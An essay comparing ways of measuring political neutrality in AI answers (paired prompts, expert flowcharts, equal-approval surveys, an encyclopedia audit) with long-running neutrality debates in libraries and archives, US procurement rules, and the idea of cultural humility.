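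The second score's name, "Helpfulness Consistency", is misleading. A judge grades each answer separately, and the score is the average of the grades. If the three possible grades are evenly spaced, a model that is partly helpful to both sides gets the same score as one that is fully helpful to the left and useless to the right. The tone score may reflect some of this imbalance, since its judge sees both answers together.

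Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to give more balanced answers. For each topic they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, then rewarded the model most when its answer fell midway between them. They multiplied this reward by a score for helpfulness, so that a balanced but useless answer earned little or nothing. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for tone and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness, higher than any leading model they tested. The midpoint is a sensible target for tone but not for facts, since the midpoint between two conflicting death tolls is not necessarily the correct number.

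### Standards that depend on the question

The slavery example suggests that no single kind of answer is neutral for every prompt. Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built this idea into its standards for AI answers about the news, which it set out in May 2026 and described in more detail in October. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed senior people from journalism, intelligence, law and other fields, and turned their reasoning into a flowchart. The judge first decides what type of prompt the user has written and then applies the rules for that type. Purely factual questions are one type. The rules for the others work roughly like this, with the revolt as the example:

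- **Directed** ("Make the officials' case"): Making the case is neutral. Refusing to make it is a failure.
- **Loaded** ("Why did those ungrateful people revolt?"): The system should correct the premise without overcorrecting, for instance by turning the answer into a tribute to the rebels.
- **Normative** ("Should the country celebrate the revolt?"): The system should present the positions in a balanced way and not steer the user.
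- **Open-ended** ("What should people make of the revolt today?"): The system may call the matter nuanced only if it really is complicated, not as cover for a one-sided answer.

An essay blaming outside agitators would therefore pass for the directed prompt but probably fail for the open-ended one. The standards also penalise treating a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one.

Two experts who applied the standards separately had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is decent agreement for a concept so hard to define. The same organisation's experts agreed much less, at 0.39, on whether individual claims in AI answers were true. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be. For example, one claim began "Most states openly say", and it was unclear how much evidence "most" required.

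*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test four models on 3,135 prompts about politics and the news. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the neutrality standard on 82.2% of prompts. Its failures that had a clear direction leaned left 12.7 times as often as right. Grok 4.3 leaned right 4.2 times as often as left. Three of the models also appear in Phan and colleagues' test.

| Model | Share of neutral answers (Wilde and colleagues) | Score for even tone (Phan and colleagues) | Score for helpfulness (Phan and colleagues) |
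|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The models rank in the same order in the first two columns, which is mildly reassuring, but their scores differ widely between the columns. A figure such as "83% neutral" therefore means little unless readers know how it was measured. Neutrality is also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 came third of the four models for neutrality, but 91.1% of its answers contained no false claim, against 58.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders cannot check the whole procedure, because Forum AI keeps the full flowcharts private. The automated judge for neutrality was Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier version of one of the models tested, although it matched the experts' verdicts well on about 160 held-out answers.

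### Maximum equal approval

Under Forum AI's standards, experts decide what is neutral. Another approach is to ask people who disagree with one another. Andrew Hall, who later worked on those standards, and two co-authors studied whether Americans saw a slant in AI answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. But avoiding slant is an easy standard to meet, because even a refusal to answer can meet it.

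Stray and colleagues' standard, maximum equal approval, sets a higher one. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that an answer y gets from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let P be the set of answers that nobody can improve on for one side without losing approval on the other, known as the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer y* is then the answer in P with the smallest gap:

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

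Suppose a developer has four answers to choose from:

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No, both sides prefer B |
| D | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 | Yes |

C pleases both sides equally, but the developer rules it out because B pleases both sides more. B has the smallest gap of the remaining three, so the developer chooses it. If the developer had minimised the gap without checking the frontier first, they would have chosen C, which is worse for both sides.

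Developers could measure imbalance in other ways, such as by the ratio of the two scores or by the score of the less satisfied side. B wins by all of these measures. In theory, the choice of measure doesn't matter if the frontier is continuous and each side has some answers it likes better than the other side does, because the frontier then contains exactly one point of equal approval. It can matter when there are only a few answers to choose from. If the options on the frontier were (0.90, 0.60) and (0.55, 0.80), the second would have the smaller gap (0.25 against 0.30), but the first would have the higher score for its less satisfied side (0.60 against 0.55).

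Stray and colleagues tested this standard in their survey of 7,434 Americans and published the ratings in May 2026 as a dataset called PARETO. For each of the 20 issues, they found ten Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. They then collected eight answers to each post, 1,600 in all. Five were ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

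On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal one. They were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won outright on 12. Grok's ordinary answers scored almost as evenly, at 0.60 and 0.61, but reached the frontier on only one issue.

People like answers that agree with them. One-sided answers that took the reader's side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, about 0.06 higher than balanced answers scored with each group. Balance lowered approval much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On average, though, the loss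 is small enough that a company could plausibly offer balanced answers without driving its users away.

People can approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to give lower ratings to misleading arguments from the other side, which would make answers more accurate, but they have not tested this.

Another measure, OvertonScore, reflects the share of views in the Overton window that an answer includes. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. An answer that covers three out of five of these views would get roughly 0.6. Stray and colleagues, in their review of related work, credit the measure to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who ran a study with 1,208 participants. Adding a missing view always raises the score, even if the answer becomes too long to read. Under maximum equal approval, readers can mark an answer down for being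 tedious. OvertonScore may be more useful for checking a summary of a long historical dispute, where the usual fault is leaving a view out, though somebody still has to decide which views are inside the window.

### An audit of two encyclopedias

Most of these tests use short answers to single prompts. A July 2026 audit by Vlahos and colleagues examined whole encyclopedia articles, which are closer to what museums and archives publish. It compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by the AI model Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia.

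Vlahos and colleagues collected 1,394 pairs of English-language articles about people who had served in governments around the world. They gave each politician nine ideology scores based on experts' ratings of the politician's party. Four AI models then used the eight requirements drawn from Wikipedia's policy to rate every article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour.

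The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia tended to portray politicians of the economic right favourably and socially liberal ones more harshly. Wikipedia had a weaker slant, in favour of politicians who supported LGBT equality and immigration. Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and about 6% in Wikipedia's.

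A test based on Wikipedia's own policy could favour Wikipedia. To check for this, Vlahos and colleagues removed the policy's definition of neutrality from the prompt and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This only partly resolves the concern, because AI models learn from Wikipedia and may have already absorbed its idea of neutrality.

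The judges' ratings also varied widely in strictness. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%, and all four judges gave the same rating less than a quarter of the time. The ranking of the two encyclopedias therefore looks sounder than either percentage, and nobody has yet compared the ratings with human ones. The study also cannot detect bias in who gets an article, because it compares only existing pairs of articles. Of 6,846 politicians with ideology scores, only 1,836 had articles that the researchers could match in both encyclopedias, mostly because the others lacked an entry in at least one.

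### Reaching culture and history

This evidence is strongest for arguments about current policy, mainly in the United States, though some of it covers culture and history. *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5* says culture and identity make up 16.8% of the topics in OpenAI's test, and Forum AI's prompts include historical events. But Forum AI measures political lean only as left or right in the American sense, and Vlahos and colleagues leave articles on history for later work.

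Methods can apply more widely than results. Stray and colleagues' formula works for any two groups whose approval somebody can measure, such as descendants of the colonised and descendants of the officials. It also gives a small group the same weight as a large one, which could suit a minority whose history is disputed. But the group first has to count as a side. Under the rule that a view needs n/k supporters, 5,000 descendants in a country of 10 million would fall far short. They might qualify if the population were limited to people with a connection to the revolt, but then whether they qualify would depend mostly on the choice of population.

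Paired prompts are harder to transfer because someone has to decide which prompts are counterparts. Phan and colleagues treat Islam as the left-coded counterpart of Christianity, which may fit American politics but would make little sense in a Muslim-majority country. Historical disputes often have no natural pair. Requests to defend a colonial government and to defend its subjects look alike, but the surviving evidence for the two sides is rarely equal, and two essays of equal length and confidence could hide that.

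The tests cover names least. Anthropic's preference for neutral terminology "where possible" is the published rule closest to the problem of Maris's portrait, but it gives no guidance for cases where a neutral title is inaccurate, as "Young Woman with a Fan" was. A system could also pass every paired prompt about whether museums should rename paintings and still use the 1970s title in a caption.

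None of these tests covers disputes over who may tell a story. If a community does not want outsiders to describe a sacred object, a balanced answer that describes the object and then reports the objection still goes against the community's wishes. A system that declined to describe the object for that reason could score worse, because several of these tests penalize refusals.

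## Objections to neutrality as a goal, and the replies

Even if a developer can make an AI system reasonably neutral, in whichever sense it has chosen, it still has to decide whether neutrality is worth pursuing. Librarians have argued about this for more than fifty years, and many of the arguments people now make about AI appeared first in library journals.

Dudley and Wright (2022), in *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice*, date the start of the dispute to 1972, when the American librarian David Berninghausen argued that librarians should not campaign for social causes outside their expertise. He thought political bias would compromise readers' intellectual freedom. According to Macdonald and Birdi (2020), in *The concept of neutrality*, a critic replied the next year that Berninghausen had overlooked the bias already present in society.

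### The case for neutrality

Defenders of neutrality start with respect for readers' own judgement. Someone who asks why a colonial revolt broke out can usually weigh the explanations herself, and a system that quietly pushes her towards one of them makes that judgement for her. One of the seven British librarians whom Macdonald and Birdi interviewed wanted to teach people to evaluate sources without "leading them to one particular view or another". Another remembered a colleague who had a huge film collection at home and built up a parallel one at work, treating the library as his own.

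The librarian John Wenzler thinks that even critics of neutrality accept this argument in practice. In *ALAlienation*, he recalls a 2015 conference session that presented neutrality as a fiction. A librarian in the audience described helping a man whose politics disturbed her. She kept her opinions to herself and found him what he wanted, and the others in the room approved. Wenzler wondered why people who admired such a clear example of neutrality were also telling him that neutrality was a myth.

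Some critics want librarians to steer readers. HxLibraries' *A librarian, a priest, and a prison warden walk into a bar* quotes one of them, Lawrence, who would recommend diverse books to all readers, "even those who actively disprefer them", and considers the harm to their autonomy minimal. That may be true when one librarian recommends one novel, but a chatbot can push millions of people in the same direction, and Fisher and colleagues warn that a biased answer can sway even users who know about the bias. The case for neutrality based on respect for people's autonomy is therefore stronger for AI systems than for librarians.

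A second argument starts from Rawls's claim that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still reach different views about how to live. Dudley and Wright build their defence of libraries on his idea of a small shared morality, and Wenzler (2019), in *Neutrality and Its Discontents*, draws on Rawls and two other liberal philosophers, Ronald Dworkin and Martha Nussbaum. A museum may know more than its visitors about who started a revolt, but it has no comparable expertise on whether the country should celebrate the revolt, so it has less reason to give visitors its own answer to that question. This argument supports neutrality about values and perhaps some names, but not about a death toll.

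The third argument is about trust. Dudley and Wright argue that in public policy a fair process matters at least as much as the result, because people who lose a dispute will keep trusting an institution only if they think it treated them fairly. A public library also needs money from taxpayers of every party. Stray and colleagues' survey gives this argument some support, since opposing groups often approved of the same AI answer, though approving of one answer is very different from trusting an institution for years.

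None of this requires indifference. Em Claire Knowles, an assistant dean at the Simmons library school, defends a neutrality that librarians have to work at, through equal access and the careful checking of sources, in Simmons SLIS's *Can libraries be neutral?*

Neutrality does require limits. In American Libraries' *Are Libraries Neutral?*, a speaker points out that when one side wants a book kept and the other wants it removed, the library has to do one or the other. The library therefore cannot be neutral about removing books, though it can still be neutral between the authors on its shelves. Macdonald (2022), in *LIS neutrality*, likewise suggests that neutrality may hold within a limited scope. Limiting its scope seems the most promising way to defend neutrality for AI as well.

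In 2021 the council of the American Library Association (ALA) resolved that the profession's "misplaced emphasis on neutrality" had encouraged white supremacy, and the association later added to its code of ethics a duty to advance racial and social justice. Dudley and Wright object that the new duty has no practical limits and leaves open who decides which people are the oppressors. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2024) calls the ALA's message incoherent, because the association also says that libraries must provide "an impartial environment".

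Working librarians may be less divided over neutrality than their journals are. In interviews with seven librarians, Macdonald and Birdi found a view that the literature had missed, which they call ambivalent. One librarian mentioned a Holocaust denier whose books most university libraries stock but a few have dropped, and could not say which libraries were right. Another wanted staff to show no support for any party or movement, but also thought social issues might matter more than neutrality. The interviews show that one person can hold several views on neutrality at once, though seven people are too few to show how common such views are.

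### Whether claiming neutrality hides bias

Huang and Liem think people have a better chance of dealing with their biases if they stop claiming to be neutral. Tai (2021), in *Cultural Humility as a Framework for Anti-Oppressive Archival Description*, goes further and asks archivists to denounce neutrality openly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone who describes a disputed past does so from some standpoint.
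2. People who call their descriptions neutral stop looking for the effects of that standpoint, and so do their readers.
3. People rarely correct a bias they are not looking for.
4. Claiming neutrality therefore makes bias last longer.

While surveying the collections of a library where she worked, Tai kept finding the word "internment" for the US government's incarceration of more than 110,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Survivors and Japanese American groups have publicly rejected the word because it plays down what happened. But it sounds like a plain administrative term, so a cataloguer who wanted to sound neutral could easily have picked it and never reconsidered.

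The second premise is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence, but neither Tai nor Huang and Liem tested it. Macdonald and Birdi cite some older studies of what libraries bought. A 1997 study found that Canadian research libraries subscribed less to publications with more marginal viewpoints. A 1998 study found that only twelve academic libraries held more than half the titles in the Alternative Press Index, a guide to periodicals outside the mainstream. These studies show lopsided collections in a profession that prized neutrality. They do not compare libraries that claimed neutrality with libraries that didn't, so they cannot show that claiming neutrality caused or hid the imbalance.

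*The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010) offers better evidence, though from a different field. In its three experiments, 445 people with managerial experience recommended bonuses and other rewards for employees. When the materials presented the company as a meritocracy, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman. This suggests that an institution's claim to be fair can make the people inside it less fair. But awarding a bonus is quite unlike describing a photograph, and the experiments did not test whether the bias became harder for outsiders to find.

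The best reply is that a developer can publish its rule and the test results without calling any answer neutral. Published rules can also make bias easier to find. Vlahos and colleagues could audit Grokipedia because they could check it against eight requirements from Wikipedia's policy, and paired prompts work only because a developer has promised to treat the two sides alike. A statement such as "I write from a particular standpoint" is much harder to test.

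The reply fails when a developer claims neutrality without publishing evidence for it. A museum that labels its captions "neutral descriptions generated by AI" encourages visitors to trust them without providing a way to check them. On present evidence, the objection is a good reason to remove such labels but only a weak reason to give up neutrality as a goal.

### Neutral rules and unequal records

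Critics of the neutral archivist have a different complaint, which would hold even if everyone were honest about their standpoint:

1. The surviving record is unequal, because powerful people had more chance to write documents and more say over what was kept.
2. A neutral system applies the same rule to every document.
3. The same rule, applied to an unequal record, produces an unequal account.
4. Neutral treatment therefore repeats the old inequality and makes it look impartial.

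Tai traces the ideal these critics attack to the British archivist Hilary Jenkinson, who in the 1940s described the good archivist as a selfless "devotee of Truth". Tai also quotes the archivist Bergis Jules, who wrote that "in the name of neutrality, we're erasing people, communities and their humanity" from the record.

A neutral rule can even make an imbalance worse. Suppose the museum digitises only the typed pages in the archive of 90 official documents and 10 petitions, because software reads type more reliably. If 80% of the official documents are typed but only 40% of the petitions are, the AI system receives 72 official documents and 4 petitions. The petitioners' share drops from 10% to about 5%, although nobody treated any document differently because of who wrote it. Macdonald and Birdi report a similar argument about libraries, that librarians choose new books from journals that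 favour the big publishers, so small presses lose out before anyone has judged their books.

Defenders of neutrality can accept all this and still reject the conclusion, because the third premise is true of a rule that counts documents but not of every neutral rule. A librarian who wants a balanced collection can seek out small presses because the usual channels leave them out, and several of Macdonald and Birdi's interviewees regarded balance as part of neutrality. The studies of lopsided holdings also make sense as criticism only if libraries ought to hold a fair range of views, so much of the objection looks like a demand for better neutrality.

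I would not extend that to all of it.

 

No rule can give space to petitions that nobody wrote or that an official burned. A system can only state that they are missing, and someone who knows the history has to tell it that. How far the system should compensate also depends on why the record is unequal, and the two sides may disagree about the reason. Descendants of the officials might say that few people petitioned because few had complaints.

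Dudley and Wright answer that librarians should bring every affected group into the discussion. They borrow this approach from urban planning, where professionals have long had to mediate between groups with unequal power. A museum could do the same by asking both sets of descendants how its system should divide the space. This keeps neutrality as the goal but gives up the idea that a neutral expert can work out the rule alone.

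### Balance and settled facts

The next objection is that neutrality misleads people about questions that evidence has settled:

1. Readers treat the way an account presents two views as a sign of how well supported each one is.
2. A neutral account presents opposing views alike.
3. On a settled question, the views do not have similar support.
4. A neutral account therefore leaves readers less sure of the truth than they should be.

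Experiments support the first premise. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of news article. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against, one presented only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. Medical researchers had found no such link years earlier. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. This belief helped explain their lower certainty.

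The standard reply is that the second premise is false, because neutrality under Wikipedia's rule of due weight does not require equal space.

This reply needs some care, because people can misjudge how far experts agree even when they are told how many hold each view. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reports an experiment in which every participant saw a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling the issues with strong agreement from those without it. An AI system that writes "nearly all historians reject this" and then gives each side a paragraph may have the same effect. The system has to apply due weight to the whole answer, including whom it quotes.

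Libraries can avoid some of this difficulty because they mostly provide access rather than write answers. In 2022 the well-known librarian Nancy Pearl argued that libraries should not ban books for being wrong, and used Holocaust denial as her example. She recanted after fierce criticism on Twitter. Wenzler still defends the principle behind her remark, and it is at least coherent, since a library can shelve a denier's book without presenting it as the equal of a scholarly history. A chatbot needs a stricter rule than a library because it writes one account in one voice.

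Due weight also depends on knowing which questions are settled. Doctors have a large body of evidence about vaccines, but historians often have a few damaged files that can plausibly be read in several ways. An account that gives two of those readings equal space may be accurate.

### Who decides what is neutral

The last objection is political:

1. "Neutral" has several meanings, and evidence alone cannot choose between them.
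2. Somebody therefore has to choose, and it is usually whoever holds power.
3. Powerful people often have a stake in the disputes that the rule will cover.
4. An official rule of neutrality can therefore impose one side's view under a neutral name.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires US federal agencies to buy only large language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user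 asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Supporters of the order start from a reasonable premise, that a government can expect an AI system it pays for to be accurate. The order's main example is a serious historical error by an image model, which changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order applies only to what the federal government buys, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate the private market. It also lets companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgements, for instance by publishing the instructions a model receives. This is surprisingly close to Tai's view that archivists should disclose their standpoint.

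The problem is how the order defines DEI. It includes "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" in the definition, but names no dogma of the political right. Suppose the National Park Service, a federal agency, bought a model to answer visitors' questions at Manzanar, one of the camps where the government held Japanese Americans, and a visitor asked why they were held there. In 1988 Congress blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria, and a failure of political leadership". A similar answer from the model would seem historically accurate under the first principle, but an official could decide that it incorporates the concept of "systemic racism" and so violates the second.

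One way to test such a definition is to reverse it. A later president could keep the order's wording but replace DEI with nationalism and list American exceptionalism and colour-blindness among the suspect concepts. Supporters of the present order would surely call that biased.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government may choose what it buys for itself, but called the order an attempt to censor the development of models that the public also uses. That worry is plausible because a company may find it cheaper to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

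Officials have since softened the wording, but they still judge whether models are neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It directs agencies to update their buying rules by 11 March 2026 and to ask vendors for documents about each model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for more, such as the results of paired-prompt tests, but the guidance sets no minimum score.

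The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned "unbiased AI principles" into a contract clause in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took longer. Its June draft still required models to follow the principles, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, and the principles were one of the main points of dispute, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

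| Document | What it asks of a model | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| White House order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as DEI" | The agency that buys the model |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | The agency, using the vendor's documents |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | No party, ideology or viewpoint favoured or disfavoured by default | The vendor runs tests that the government defines or approves, and the government decides whether the vendor has failed |
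| GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | The government may run its own tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The Energy Department's wording passes the reversal test, since it protects every viewpoint alike. Taken literally, though, it is too broad, because a model that treats Holocaust denial as false would violate it by disfavouring a viewpoint. The clause also requires factual answers, which presumably rules out that reading, but it sets no priority between the two requirements. A vendor that fails to fix a problem can lose payment.

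GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the agency planned to add it to its main government-wide purchasing schedule on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause lets the government test for "other factors determined by the Government" and suspend a model at any time. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

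Any official standard carries the same danger, whatever its politics. The ALA's resolution made one answer to the neutrality debate official, and Wenzler remembers a young librarian telling him that she could no longer defend neutrality at work. Forum AI's experts and Wikipedia's editors also decide for other people what counts as neutral. A rule requiring cultural humility would need someone to decide whose corrections count.

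The danger is greater in some cases than in others. Anyone can read Wikipedia's policy, argue about it in public and watch other editors respond, and a reader who dislikes the result can go elsewhere. A company that sells to the US government has fewer alternatives, and under GSA's clause it may not know in advance what the government will test for. The control objection is therefore strongest when a powerful judge applies an open-ended test, even if the rule's definition is fair. An agency could answer much of this objection by publishing its test prompts and the reasons for each finding, and by letting someone outside the government hear appeals.

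## What cultural humility means, and whether a machine can have it

The main alternative to neutrality, cultural humility, comes from American medicine. In the 1990s medical schools wanted to prepare doctors for patients from many backgrounds, and they usually called this goal cultural competence. Two physicians in California, Tervalon and Murray-García (1998), proposed humility instead in *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence*. They defined it as a lifelong commitment to examining and criticising oneself, redressing the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and building mutually beneficial, non-paternalistic partnerships with communities. They worried that schools would treat competence as a finite body of knowledge that students master once and then prove in an exam.

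Their main example comes from their own experience. A middle-aged Latina woman was moaning a few hours after surgery, and a Latino doctor remarked that she seemed to be in a lot of pain. The nurse, who was African American, dismissed his remark. She had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients over-express their pain.

The case shows how general knowledge of a culture can displace evidence about the person present. Even if what the nurse learned in her course had been true, she would have been wrong to dismiss the patient's moaning as evidence of pain. Suppose half of all patients at this stage are in severe pain, and 90% of those moan. Among patients who are not in severe pain, suppose 30% of Hispanic patients moan, against 10% of others. A Hispanic patient who moans then has a 75% chance of being in severe pain, and another patient who moans has a 90%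 chance. The generalisation would justify less confidence that the Hispanic patient was in severe pain, but the moaning would still have raised the chance from 50% to 75%.

One anecdote cannot show how often courses have this effect. Tervalon and Murray-García also cite research suggesting that ignorance is not the main problem. In one emergency department, Latinos were half as likely as white patients to receive painkillers for the same kinds of broken bone. A follow-up study there found that doctors rated the two groups' pain equally, so more facts about Latino culture would probably not have helped.

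They still value cultural knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves lines on the skin, might mistake the marks on a Cambodian child for signs of abuse. They want doctors to keep learning, assess each patient afresh and admit when they do not know.

An AI system can make the nurse's mistake about an object. One model labelled a dish European even though it had named the dish's American maker. Some AI researchers still test for competence. *CCBENCH* (2026), for example, uses health queries to assess how well language models handle cultural norms that users only imply. Such tests are useful for cases like coining, but a model that knows the norms could still apply them to someone who does not follow them.

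### From the clinic to the archive

The term spread to nursing, social work and other fields without a settled meaning. Foronda, Baptiste and Reinholdt (2015), in *Cultural Humility*, analysed 62 articles from 2009 to 2014 and sorted the words that writers used for it. They found five attributes:

- openness to new ideas
- awareness of one's own limits, values and effect on others
- egolessness, which includes seeing everyone as having equal worth
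- supportive interactions with other people
- continual self-reflection and self-critique

This list changes the 1998 definition in two ways. Tervalon and Murray-García made partnerships part of the practice, whereas Foronda and colleagues list them among its results. Foronda and colleagues also treat an imbalance of power as a condition that precedes cultural humility, though their account of egolessness includes flattening hierarchies. They warn that many of the articles repeated the 1998 definition, so the agreement they found partly reflects one influential source.

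Tai brought cultural humility into archival description and made it more demanding. Her framework combines lifelong learning and self-reflection, challenges to power imbalances, and accountability for institutions as well as individuals. The 1998 editorial recommended that trainees reflect on their own backgrounds in journals and small groups. Tai wants archivists to disclose their positionality, the social position from which they describe something, and to reject the idea of a neutral archive. She opens her article by stating that she is a mixed-race Chinese American woman who works as an archivist at an academic institution.

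One of her examples is Archives for Black Lives in Philadelphia, a group that published advice on correcting racist descriptions. The writers were mostly white women, and they disclosed this. They also raised more than $1,000 to pay Black archivists to review the advice. The review seems more valuable than the disclosure because it could improve the advice as well as tell readers where it came from.

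Tai also quotes the nursing scholar Amy Levi, who thinks it "impossible to be adequately knowledgeable about cultures other than one's own". That is hard to reconcile with the coining example, in which a doctor needs one fact about Cambodian medicine and can learn it.

Huang and Liem define cultural humility less strictly, as the ability to acknowledge how people's backgrounds influence their work and to find suitable ways of dealing with that influence. They say dataset makers should accept that the world view they present is "not the one and only, canonical world view" and may need adjusting. They also want communities to take part, but they treat this as a separate principle, so by their definition a dataset maker could practise cultural humility without talking to anyone the data describe.

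### A modest and a full reading

These writers disagree about how much cultural humility includes. The narrower definition is admitting one's standpoint and accepting correction. The broader one also requires shifting some authority to the people described.

| Source | Admitting a standpoint | Accepting correction | Sharing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tervalon and Murray-García | Through self-critique | Yes | Yes, through partnerships |
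| Foronda and colleagues | Through self-awareness | Yes | Partly, and mostly as a result |
| Tai | In public | Yes, with visible revisions | Yes, with payment |
| Huang and Liem | In a dataset's documentation | Yes | Under a separate principle |

Tervalon and Murray-García support the full reading, as does Tai. Huang and Liem's definition supports the modest one, and Foronda and colleagues fall in between. *Beyond Bias* is close to the full reading, since it treats cultural practitioners as "co-creators of generative infrastructures" and reports workshop participants' concerns about ownership and consent.

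Even on the full reading, cultural humility need not mean deferring on every question. Tervalon and Murray-García want the doctor to give up the role of expert to the patient, but their example concerns the patient's own life. Only he can explain how being a Mexican American, a father, a mechanic and a night-school student affects his illness, but that does not make him the expert on reading his X-ray.

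The modest reading is compatible with neutrality of aim and of procedure. A developer who gives each side half of the summary of the colonial archive can also state that officials wrote 90 of the 100 documents, that the developer chose the 50/50 rule, and that the summary may change. These statements don't favour either side, though the developer can no longer present the summary as having no point of view. Foronda and colleagues found that "having neutrality" was one of the phrases health writers used for egolessness.

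The full reading is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because correcting an imbalance of power usually means treating the stronger and weaker parties differently. If descendants of the colonised can change the summary and descendants of the officials cannot, the museum has not applied the same rule to both. Letting everyone review the passages about their own ancestors would be neutral, but it may leave the old imbalance in place. Compensatory neutrality fits the full reading better, since it allows unequal treatment to make up for an unequal start. But people will accept it as neutral only if they accept the museum's account of who had the power.

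### Telling it apart from similar ideas

Several other ideas resemble cultural humility, and each has a simple test. Passing either of the first two tests does not establish cultural humility, and answering yes to any of the last three is evidence against it.

| Idea | Test |
|---|---|
| Cultural safety | Do the people on the receiving end judge that they were safe from being demeaned? |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Of the claims made with 70% confidence, are about 70% true? |
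| Relativism | Does the describer treat every account as equally true? |
| Deference | Does the other person's view win whatever the evidence? |
| Mere politeness | After a justified complaint, does only the tone change? |

Māori nurses in New Zealand developed the idea of cultural safety in the late 1980s. Under this idea, the patient or family decides whether care was safe, whereas cultural humility concerns what the carer does. An archivist could practise humility by disclosing her standpoint, consulting widely and revising her work, and still write something that some descendants find demeaning.

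Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, and a calibrated model can still mislead. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a model has 70% confidence in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. But if it presents every answer as plain fact, anyone who believes them all will be wrong about 15. Wording that conveyed the model's uncertainty would fix that. It would not help with a model that predicts, with well-judged confidence, that a 1970s catalogue would call Maris's portrait "Little Negress" and never flags the title as an insult. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that all reasoning depends on a frame chosen beforehand, which is invisible from inside. Cultural humility includes doubting the catalogue's categories, which calibration does not test because it measures errors within them.

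Cultural humility does not require relativism. Tai argues that replacing words such as "internment" makes descriptions more historically accurate, which makes sense only if some descriptions are more accurate than others.

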